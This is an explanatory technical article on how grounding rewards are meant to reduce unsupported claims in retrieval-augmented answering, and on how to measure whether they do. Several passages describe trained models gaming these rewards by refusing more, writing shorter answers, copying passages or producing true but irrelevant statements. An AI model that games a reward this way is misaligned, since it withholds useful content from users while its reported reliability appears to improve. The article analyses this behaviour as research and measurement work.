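# Testing whether grounding rewards reduce hallucination in retrieval-augmented question answering

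## How grounding rewards are meant to work

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using documents fetched by a search step as well as what it learned in training. Search engines and AI assistants use RAG partly because readers can check an answer against its sources. However, the model can still add claims that are not in the sources. A grounding reward is a training signal meant to reduce these additions. It gives higher scores to answers that stay within the fetched passages, cite them accurately or decline for good reason, and training shifts the model towards high-scoring answers. Whether this makes the additions rarer has to be tested carefully, because several quite different changes in the model's writing can raise the score.

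### Answering from passages

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) described a system with two parts, a retriever and a generator. Its passages came from Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. The retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors, then picks the passages whose vectors best match the question's. The generator, a language model, then writes an answer given the question and the retrieved passages.

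In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked their system where the ancestors of the domestic goat originated. The search returned a page on the history of goats, including a passage that lists goats among the earliest domesticated animals and traces them to the wild bezoar ibex of western Asia. Suppose a model given that passage writes, "Domestic goats descend from the bezoar ibex of western Asia (passage 1). Herders first tamed them about 10,000 years ago (passage 1)." Each sentence makes one claim, meaning one checkable statement. The passage supports the first claim, but the second is unsupported, despite its citation, because the passage gives no date.

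In grounding, a hallucination is a claim that the retrieved passages do not support, like the second one. Such a claim can still be true, and archaeologists do date the taming of goats to roughly that time.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) give notation for this distinction in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. For a reference text $R$ and a claim $c$, $R \not\models c$ means that $R$ lacks sufficient evidence for $c$, while $R \models \neg c$ means that $R$ contradicts $c$. Lack of support is the weaker condition, since many unsupported claims don't contradict $R$. Valjakka and colleagues worry about trivia benchmarks that are meant to measure truth but in practice measure support, and so penalise correct elaborations. They note that support is often the intended target in retrieval-augmented answering.

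An answer can also be supported by its source but false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, Menick and colleagues' system replied "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported, even though it is false.

Readers want true answers, but grounding rewards train models to give supported ones, mostly because support is easier to check. A judge needs only the claim and the passages to check support, whereas factuality requires an external oracle, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) puts it. As a result, even a perfectly grounded model is only as reliable as its sources.

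A second drawback is that a reward for staying within the passages discourages correct answers from the model's own weights as well as invented ones. The goat date presumably came from those weights, and knowledge stored there is often right. Lewis and colleagues looked at questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Their system still got 11.8% of them right. Many of those correct answers would count as hallucinations under the definition above.

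### From preferences to a training signal

The machinery for grounding rewards comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer in each pair is better. From these choices they train a reward model, a network $r_\phi(x, y)$ that assigns a number to answer $y$ given prompt $x$ (here, the question plus its passages). Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers the winner $y_w$ to the loser $y_l$:

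$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of one point corresponds to about a 73% chance. Only gaps matter: adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction. A score from such a model therefore has no natural zero, and nobody can read it as a rate of supported claims.

In the third stage, the model $\pi_\theta$ learns to write answers that score well without straying too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this training (the base model):

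$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the trained model's distribution over answers moves away from the base model's, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the trained model close to the kind of answers the reward model learned from, where its scores are accurate, and helps prevent the trained model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

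The standard algorithm for this stage, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes a lot of compute because it samples fresh answers throughout training and also trains a value network to predict how much reward to expect. Most work on grounding instead uses one of two methods that need less compute.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues turn that solution round, so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, which leaves a loss computable directly from the pairs. If $d(y)$ stands for the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at answer $y$, the loss is

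$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger push where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. In its basic form DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the sampling and drops the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced it. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and the group itself supplies the standard of comparison:

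$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the answer's advantage. In the basic version, every token in the answer gets this advantage, so training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. The KL penalty is added directly to the loss.

Suppose four answers to the goat question have supported shares of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two-sentence answer quoted earlier is half supported, which is the average here, so this step neither reinforces its supported sentence nor discourages its unsupported one. Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. With scores of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the top answer's advantage is 1.73, higher than in the first example even though its lead is much smaller. The textbook *Reinforcement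 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

Two early systems applied the human-rated version to answers with sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser, collect quotations and write an answer with references. They gathered about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. In the full procedure, a rater judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked each claim's level of support, compared the two answers on unsupported information and other qualities, and then chose the more useful answer overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference or common knowledge backed it, which is a looser standard than support from the passages.

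Training used only the final overall rating. The instructions put unsupported information at the top of the criteria for that rating, so the reward combined support with coherence, relevance and everything else a rater noticed. Raters preferred the largest model's answers after reinforcement learning to its earlier answers 58% of the time. The best system used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, without reinforcement learning. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggested that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot.

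GopherCite, the DeepMind system behind the goat question, came closer to measuring support. It attached a verbatim quotation to each answer, and raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply, whether the quotation supported all of it, and which of two answers they preferred. The reward model was trained to predict the preference and, as a secondary task, whether an answer was both supported and plausible. Menick and colleagues reported how often raters found answers both supported and plausible on 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5, a collection of "explain like I'm five" questions from Reddit.

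| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 by reward score | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best by reward score | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of training, and it shows a gain of about ten points on both sets. Each figure has a 90% interval of seven to eight points either way, so the intervals overlap, though both sets show a gain. Picking among many answers helped more than training did. The measure scores whole answers on support and plausibility combined, and tests them against the one quotation the model chose, so it is not an unsupported-claim rate (the share of an answer's claims that the passages do not support).

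GopherCite also provided early evidence that a supported answer may not be true. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of the supervised model's reranked answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

### Rewards with no human rater

Each WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, or roughly 3,600 hours for the whole set. People working at that speed cannot score every answer that a GRPO run samples. But the objective works with any function that turns an answer into a number, so a program can replace the rater while the sampling, the KL penalty and the update rule stay the same. "RLHF-style" therefore now covers a good deal of training without human feedback. Rewards from checkers, automatic models that decide whether a passage supports a claim, have become common. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*,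 describe the supported share of an answer as a signal that developers now use both as a reward for reinforcement learning and to rank pairs for DPO.

Rewards learned from preferences are the closest to the original pipeline. *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) kept the pairs and the reward model but used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and attribution. Human annotators agreed with o3-mini on 81% of a sample of pairs. Since hallucination is one of four criteria, an answer with more unsupported claims can still win a comparison. More recent work, such as *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), extends reward models to specialist fields and to the decision not to answer.

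A support checker targets the outcome more directly. In the version that Pham and colleagues define, a checker $g$ estimates the probability that passages $P$ support each of an answer's $n$ sentences, and the reward is the share of sentences that reach a threshold $\kappa$:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(y_s, P) \ge \kappa\big]$$

When claims are counted by sentence, $1 - R(y)$ is the unsupported-claim rate as measured by that checker, although a model can also raise $R$ by copying the passages. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter all-or-nothing score, which is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Its setting is related but different, because the model never sees the documents while it writes. A contradiction test also doesn't penalise the goat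 date, because no passage contradicts it.

Citation rewards score whether a cited source supports the claim. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) give 0.5 points to a statement that contains the reference answer. They then add 0.5 if an entailment model (one trained to judge whether one text follows from another) finds that the cited documents support the statement, and subtract 0.5 if it does not.

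That scheme already rewards answers that match a reference, and its second training stage adds a reward for refusal. When the documents cannot answer the question, a refusal earns up to one point. When they can, attempting an answer earns 0.5 and refusing earns nothing. *GRACE* (2026) likewise checks whether the model was right to answer from the evidence, then uses word overlap to compare its extracted evidence and its answer with reference versions. Matching a reference answer shows that a claim is correct, but does not by itself show that the documents support it, since the model may have known the answer already.

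The last kind uses no outside judge. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, compare how probable a statement $r$ is under the model when only the cited sentences $E$ remain in the context $C$, and when only those sentences are missing:

$$\text{Reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

If the model could already give the goat date without passage 1, removing the passage should make little difference, and the citation scores near zero. Preference training on this signal raised an average citation score from 73.8 to 77.9. However, the two answers in each training pair contained the same statements and differed only in their citations, so the method trains a model to cite better but does not directly train it to drop the date. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) uses likelihood to score the search itself, based on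 how probable a set of documents makes the reference answer.

Developers often add several of these signals together, so it matters which one caused any improvement. *EvidenceRL* (2026) separates their effects in medical diagnosis. With a reward for correctness alone, Llama-3.2-3B reached a grounding score of 0.564. Adding a grounding reward raised that score to 0.770, while diagnostic accuracy (an F1 score) fell from 0.575 to 0.545.

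## Deciding what counts as a reduction

A developer who reports that grounding training reduced unsupported claims could mean that a smaller share of the model's claims are unsupported, that it makes fewer unsupported claims per question, that fewer of its answers contain any, or that it makes fewer claims that the passages contradict. These quantities can fall by very different amounts, and one can rise while another falls. Anyone who picks the outcome after seeing the results can therefore usually find one that makes the training look effective. The first step in choosing an outcome is to define what counts as support.

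### The attribution standard

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a careful definition. A statement $s$ is "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS) if the system supplies passages $P$ along with it and a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to $P$, $s$". In the goat example, the claim about the bezoar ibex meets this definition, but the date does not. The definition does not require $P$ to be true or trustworthy, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to separate measures.

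Many sentences mean little on their own. In one of their examples, a system answering questions about George Harrison's first solo album replies, "he was 25 years old". Before checking this, a rater has to work out from the conversation that it means Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph giving his birth date and the album's release date supports the claim, even though the rater has to subtract one from the other.

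Rashkin and colleagues had annotators first read the answer without its source and say whether they could understand all of it. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the answer. Hiding the source at first kept them strict, since people who can see it tend to use it to make sense of a vague answer. An answer failed if it contained even one unsupported span, misleading wording, or a slightly altered detail.

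The standard still leaves room for judgement. Suppose a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the answer says that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater must already know that these three films make up the trilogy. Experimenters must also decide whether a claim may combine passages. AIS allows it, whereas the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a contest that looked for at least one passage entailing the claim. To save money, the contest scored only the first 300 words of each answer, so an unsupported claim after that point did not affect the score. Rules like these change the measured hallucination rate even when the model stays the same.

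### "Not contradicted" is a weaker test

Some scores pass any claim that the passages don't contradict, so the test gets easier when the passages cover less. The goat date would pass, and so would "the first goat herders kept their animals mainly for hair" or any other claim about something passage 1 doesn't cover.

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give an extreme case. They compared five retrieval methods on 250 biomedical questions, with a control in which the model received no passages. The control scored 0.978 out of 1 on an automatic "faithfulness" metric, while the five systems with passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902. They explain that the control had no context to contradict. Under AIS, every claim in the control would have failed because the system supplied no source.

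Absence of contradiction is also a poor training target. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that retrieved documents did not contradict, it learned to write true but less relevant statements.

Contradictions still merit a separate count, because a claim that reverses its source usually does more harm than one that adds to it. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, report two rates for eight legal systems: a broad hallucination rate, which covers both unsupported and contradicted claims, and a rate for contradictions alone. For one system answering questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR), the broad rate was 5.6% of claims and the contradiction rate was 1.5%. For another system answering civil law questions, the rates were 1.2% and 6.1%. That is impossible if the broad rate includes every contradicted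 claim, so even the GDPR breakdown is doubtful. An experimenter who wants both rates should derive them from a single set of labels.

### Supported and correct are different properties

Every claim is either supported or unsupported, and either correct or incorrect, which gives four combinations. To illustrate all four with claims about goats, suppose the search also returned a passage 2, from a carelessly written web page, that traces domestic goats to the Alpine ibex.

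| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "Domestic goats descend from the bezoar ibex" (passage 1) | "Domestic goats descend from the Alpine ibex" (passage 2) |
| **Unsupported** | "Herders first tamed goats about 10,000 years ago" | "Herders first tamed goats about 2,000 years ago" |

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, built an evaluation tool around these combinations. It splits an answer into claims, then compares each with the passages and with a reference answer. Unsupported claims count as "self-knowledge" if they are correct and "hallucination" if they are incorrect. Supported but incorrect claims count as "noise sensitivity", and "faithfulness" is the share of all claims that the passages support. It follows that

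$$\text{unsupported-claim rate} = 1 - \text{faithfulness} = \text{hallucination} + \text{self-knowledge}$$

A model could therefore lower its unsupported-claim rate just by dropping unsupported claims that are correct, while keeping every false one. The tool labels a claim "incorrect" when the reference answer does not contain it, so a true detail missing from the reference counts as incorrect.

The Alpine ibex claim receives the full grounding reward. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, call such answers "faithfully wrong". They multiply the grounding reward by a correctness score, so a wrong answer gets no reward however closely it follows its documents. This method requires a reference answer for every training question.

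Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, measured both properties in AI agents handling 230 financial requests. They checked each claim first against the material the agent had retrieved or calculated, then against outside evidence where needed. They called a claim hallucinated only if the agent's material did not support it and outside evidence refuted it. GPT-6 Astra made hallucinated claims in 0.9% of its responses, but 14.78% of its claims were true but unsupported by its material. One configuration of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made hallucinated claims in 41.7% of its responses, while 1.48% of its claims were true but unsupported. Between 43% and 91% of unsupported claims were true, depending on the configuration.

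A test of grounding should count a true claim as unsupported if readers cannot confirm it from the retrieved passages. It should report correctness separately.

### Four outcomes and the decisions they serve

Once the rule for support is settled, there are four main ways to count.

| Outcome | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Share of claims that are unsupported | Whether training made what the model writes more reliable |
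| Unsupported claims per question | How much checking and correction a service will need |
| Share of answers with any unsupported claim | Whether readers can pass on a whole answer unchecked |
| Share of claims that the passages contradict | Whether the system misreports its sources too often to release |

Two of the systems in Das and colleagues' study rank differently depending on how unsupported claims are counted. Both answered 149 GDPR questions. One combined keyword search with GPT-5 and averaged 17.9 claims per answer, while the other combined a neural retriever with GPT-4 and averaged 6.9. Each system made at least one unsupported claim in 30 of its answers (20.1%). The GPT-5 system had the lower claim-level rate, 1.5% against 3.0%, but it made so many more claims that it produced more unsupported ones in total, 51 against 33.

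The 1.5% figure is the average of each answer's rate of unsupported claims. Pooling all the claims gives about 1.9%, because longer answers then carry more weight. The average is suited to questions about the typical answer, but only the pooled rate can be multiplied by the number of claims to give the total number of unsupported claims.

The share of answers with any unsupported claim depends heavily on answer length. If each of an answer's $c$ claims were unsupported with probability $u$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be $1-(1-u)^c$. If $u$ is 2%, that chance is about 10% for five claims and 45% for thirty. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers these figures, but the share of answers with an unsupported claim can still be much higher than the share of claims that are unsupported. In *AgenticFinBench*, between 0.03% and 2.38% of all claims were hallucinated,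 depending on the configuration, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of responses contained at least one hallucinated claim.

A model can therefore improve its whole-answer score just by writing less. To guard against this, the grounding benchmark in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) disqualifies answers that evade the request, in addition to failing any answer with even one unsupported informative claim. In one example, the request is for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. The answer says that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too", which the source document supports but which tells the reader almost nothing.

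### Breaking a fall into its parts

In a hypothetical example, a base model answers 100 questions with six claims each, and 60 of the 600 claims are unsupported. After training, it answers 70 of the questions with three claims each, and 10 of the 210 claims are unsupported. It refuses the other 30, and refusals contribute no claims, whether or not they were justified.

| | Base model | Trained model | Trained ÷ base |
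|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Claims per answer | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Unsupported-claim rate | 10% | 4.8% | 0.476 |
| Unsupported claims | 60 | 10 | 0.167 |
| Supported claims | 540 | 200 | 0.370 |

A developer could truthfully announce that unsupported claims fell by 83%, or that their rate fell by 52%, but readers also receive 63% fewer supported claims.

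The total is a product of four quantities. Let $Q$ be the number of questions, $a$ the answer rate, $c$ the average number of claims per answer and $u$ the pooled unsupported-claim rate. The number of questions answered is $Qa$, the number of claims is $Qac$, and the number of unsupported claims is

$$U = Q \times a \times c \times u$$

Dividing the trained model's total by the base model's cancels $Q$, since both faced the same questions:

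$$\frac{10}{60} = 0.70 \times 0.50 \times 0.476 \approx 0.167$$

Only the last factor concerns the reliability of what the model writes. If that rate had stayed at 10%, refusals and shorter answers alone would still have cut unsupported claims by 65%, to 21. The lower rate accounts for the further drop to 10.

Even the last factor can fall without the model getting better at using its passages. Pham and colleagues point out that a model that drops its riskiest sentences lowers its error rate without making any of the remaining sentences more reliable. Whether readers should welcome that depends on what else the model drops. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the model wrote biographies from memory, training cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6. Almost all of the net loss was in incorrect claims, which fell from 21.2 to 5.0, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

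Pham and colleagues report a less favourable result. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with the share of supported sentences as the reward, plus a KL penalty. Among sentences the model composed itself rather than copied, the unsupported share fell from 7.0% to 3.1%, averaged over five test sets. However, the number of supported sentences it composed fell from 2.16 to 1.59 per answer, and refusals rose from 5% to 44%. Their own method had a higher unsupported share, 5.4%, but raised the number of supported sentences to 2.97 and almost eliminated refusals. Comparing only the unsupported shares would favour the first model despite its many refusals.

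The decomposition is easiest to interpret when length and claim count barely change. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares a different kind of intervention with an untreated control, and caps generation to keep response lengths within 0.5% of each other. The number of claims changed by between −9.7% and +4.2%, while the unsupported share fell by between 35% and 74%, too much to be explained by writing fewer claims.

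### What to fix before training

For a test of whether a grounding reward improves reliability, the minimum set of outcomes is:

- the pooled unsupported-claim rate, as the primary outcome
- the answer rate and the number of claims per answer, which together with that rate give the supported and unsupported claims per question
- the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim
- the share of claims that are correct, whatever the passages say

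If contradicting a source could do serious harm, as with drug doses or legal duties, the list should also include the share of claims that contradict their sources. The experimenter should write down the rule for deciding whether a source supports a claim, and how much of each answer to score.

The answer rate and claim count also need limits, because otherwise a large loss of content can be dismissed as a side effect. Pham and colleagues flag a model if its refusal rate rises more than three percentage points above the base model's, or if its answers fall below 85% of the base model's length in words. The trained model in the worked example refuses 30 points more often, so it would exceed the refusal limit even though it halved its unsupported-claim rate.

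## Choosing the questions and passages

A test set can show a fall in unsupported claims only if the base model makes such claims on it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that some older sets leave little room for improvement. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of about 1% without web access. A grounding reward that removed all of those errors would lower the rate by only about one percentage point.

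The form of the question also affects how much unsupported detail the model is likely to add. "Where did the ancestors of the domestic goat originate?" can be answered with one claim, which is in passage 1. "How did people come to domesticate goats?" is likely to prompt dates, places and motives that passage 1 doesn't give. Many grounding studies mainly use questions like the first because a program can check a two-word answer against a reference. Tan and colleagues, for instance, used accuracy as the main measure on every benchmark in their CTRL-RAG experiments. Accuracy shows whether the model found the answer, but very little about what else it added.

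### Long answers from known passages

In 2024, Niu and colleagues released RAGTruth, a dataset of nearly 18,000 answers that six language models wrote for about 3,000 prompts. Some prompts ask questions about web passages, while others ask for summaries of news articles or descriptions of businesses based on structured data. Annotators marked the exact words that the source contradicted or did not support. These labels cover only the six models' answers, so an experimenter who gives the same prompts to a newly trained model must label its answers afresh. The existing labels are most useful for testing a hallucination checker before relying on it.

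For answers with citations, the usual choice is ALCE, which Gao and colleagues published in 2023. It combines three datasets and supplies retrieved passages of 100 words each:

- ASQA has 948 ambiguous questions. A good answer is a short paragraph covering several readings of the question, and the passages come from Wikipedia.
- QAMPARI has 1,000 questions whose answers are lists of names, also with passages from Wikipedia.
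- ELI5 has 1,000 requests for explanations, with passages from a large crawl of the web. Answers run to a paragraph or more.

All three datasets include reference material for judging correctness, but none has human labels for whether a new answer is supported. ELI5 gives a model the most opportunity to add unsupported claims, because explanations need many connecting statements and the passages often lack some of them. Each name in a QAMPARI answer is one claim, so claims are easy to count, but there are no explanatory sentences to check. A model could improve on QAMPARI by listing fewer names and still add as many unsupported claims to its explanations on other questions. Trust-Score, a measure that also credits justified refusals, uses the same three datasets.

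ExpertQA (Malaviya et al., 2023) has 2,177 questions that specialists in 32 fields wrote about their own work. The specialists also judged individual claims in several systems' answers, marking support and factual correctness separately. A developer can use ExpertQA to test whether training on general questions carries over to medicine or law. As with RAGTruth, the labels apply only to the original answers, so a new model's answers need new labels, and here experts must provide them.

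ClapNQ (Rosenthal et al., 2024) contains about 4,900 questions from Natural Questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that answers the question in roughly half the cases. Those answers usually run a few sentences and draw on separate parts of the passage. Because each question has only one short passage, a human rater can check every claim quickly. The unanswerable questions also show whether the model answers from memory when the passage lacks the answer.

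### Conversations

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) tests question answering in conversations, where the model has to work out what each question refers to and the search step has to find new passages as the subject changes. Annotators held 110 conversations with a working retrieval system, averaging 7.7 turns each. They corrected the passages it fetched and edited 92% of its answers. Each turn is one test item, for a total of 842. The passages come from four collections: Wikipedia pages from ClapNQ, posts from a financial advice forum, US government websites and a cloud provider's technical documentation. Reference answers average 97 words when the passages contain at least part of an answer.

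Retrieval gets much worse after the first turn of a conversation. The best of three search methods found 89% of the relevant passages among its top five results for opening questions, but only 47% for later ones. Most models also wrote worse answers in later turns, even when given the correct passages. A grounding reward that works on single questions may therefore be less effective in a conversation.

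In MTRAG, the history before each question contains the annotators' corrected answers, so it never includes a model's own earlier mistakes. HalluHard, described below, feeds each model's answers back to it, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. An experiment that uses only MTRAG would miss any effect of the training on errors that carry over from one answer to the next.

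MTRAG also shows how much a support score depends on the choice of passages. Katsis and colleagues had an automatic judge score human-written reference answers for 426 of the items. The answers averaged 0.86 for support when judged against the passages the annotators had selected, but 0.67 when judged against five passages retrieved by a search. If the base model and the trained model receive different passages, their scores could differ by this much even if both write the same way.

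Model-written test questions are cheaper, but they can be too easy. Katsis and colleagues generated 200 synthetic conversations over the same four collections, and every model they tested scored higher for faithfulness on these than on the human ones. They also had trouble generating unanswerable questions, because the passages usually contained at least a partial answer.

### Passages that contradict the model's memory

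When a model answers "the bezoar ibex" after reading passage 1, the passage supports the answer, but the model may have answered from memory. One way to check is to edit the passage to name the markhor, another wild goat. A model that follows the text will then answer "markhor", while one that relies on memory will still name the ibex.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *PRGB Benchmark*, automated this idea. They started from facts about Wikipedia entities in the form (entity, property, value), such as an event and its host country. They replaced the value with a placeholder, had language models write a document around it, and then generated several substitute values of the same type. The benchmark averages a model's scores on the same question over several runs, each with a different value in the document. The main experiments used three values per question, so a model that always gives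 the same remembered answer can be right at most once in three runs.

PRGB has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese items. Some require one fact, while others require combining facts from several documents or reasoning from them. PRGB also includes distracting documents at three levels of difficulty: documents about unrelated entities, documents about similar entities, and general statements that conflict with the specific case in the question. Tan and colleagues prefer swapped values to the older approach of asking about obscure facts, because newer models may have learned facts that were obscure when a benchmark came out.

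PRGB is weaker as a measure of unsupported claims. Its score depends on whether the answer gives the expected value, so a model that gives that value can add an invented sentence without lowering its score. The scoring also favours copying. Tan and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones by extracting text word for word, while larger models paraphrased and dropped details, such as the day in a date. A grounding reward could therefore raise a model's PRGB score just by teaching it to copy.

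FaithEval, which Ming and colleagues published in 2024, has about 4,900 problems of three kinds. In some, the passages lack the answer; in others, they contradict one another; and in the rest, they contradict common knowledge. The last kind tests much the same thing as PRGB. A high score on those problems has a drawback in practice, since a model that accepts any altered passage will also repeat errors from careless web pages, such as the claim that goats descend from the Alpine ibex.

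### FACTS Grounding

Most public comparisons of grounding between leading models use FACTS Grounding, which Google launched in December 2024. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each contains a full document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail, and average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. The people who wrote the requests avoided anything that needs mathematics, complex reasoning or specialist knowledge. Because the document is always relevant to the request, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can ignore irrelevant search results.

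The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Each read an answer and decided whether the document supported every claim in it that needed support, and the score averaged their verdicts. In a separate step, they looked for answers that evaded the request, like the one about wind energy quoted earlier. If all three called an answer ineligible, it counted as inaccurate.

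This step lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. It removed only the worst answers because the verdict had to be unanimous. It can catch a model that learns to say almost nothing, but it would pass a model that drops half its useful claims and still addresses the request.

Version 2, described by Cheng and colleagues, kept the same prompts but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the judging prompt. The same two models now check eligibility. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The top score was 83.6 in the first paper and 74.2 in December 2025, but no model appears in both tables, and the new judges may be stricter.

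The December 2025 release also added FACTS Search, a set of 1,884 questions that require a model to use a web search tool. One asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years. All models use the same search service, and a judge compares the final answer with a reference. FACTS Search therefore measures whether answers are correct, but not whether the pages a model found support what it wrote.

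| Model, December 2025 | Grounding | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 |

All of these companies have released newer models since, so the table is more useful for comparing the two tests than for choosing a model. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude 4.5 Opus on Search but failed nearly two-thirds of the Grounding prompts. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search, and Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), which announced the results, highlighted the resulting 55% cut in errors. On Grounding, Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points lower and made a fifth more errors. That drop is larger than the margins of error, which are about two points on each score.

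The leaderboard can't show whether Google's grounding training got worse, because the two Gemini models differ in far more than one reward and neither was also tested without its grounding training. Longer answers alone could explain the five-point drop, even if the rate of unsupported claims stayed the same. If 3% of claims were unsupported, independently of one another, about 74% of ten-claim answers would have no unsupported claims, compared with 69% of twelve-claim answers.

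The same objection applies when a company adds a grounding reward and its next model ranks higher on the leaderboard. The public set is still useful for a controlled experiment. A developer can run the base model and the trained model on all 860 prompts, use the same judges for both, and count the claims as well as the passing answers.

### HalluHard

HalluHard tests whether the sources a model cites support what it writes, in fields where mistakes can have serious consequences. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user. Outside programming, the model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims, and a judge looks for that source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source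 doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

In the February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30.2%. Its rate without search was 60.0%. Web search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. These averages mix two kinds of rate, because the programming figure is the share of responses with an error and the other three are shares of claims. The breakdown for research questions is more informative for testing a grounding reward.

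| Research questions | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
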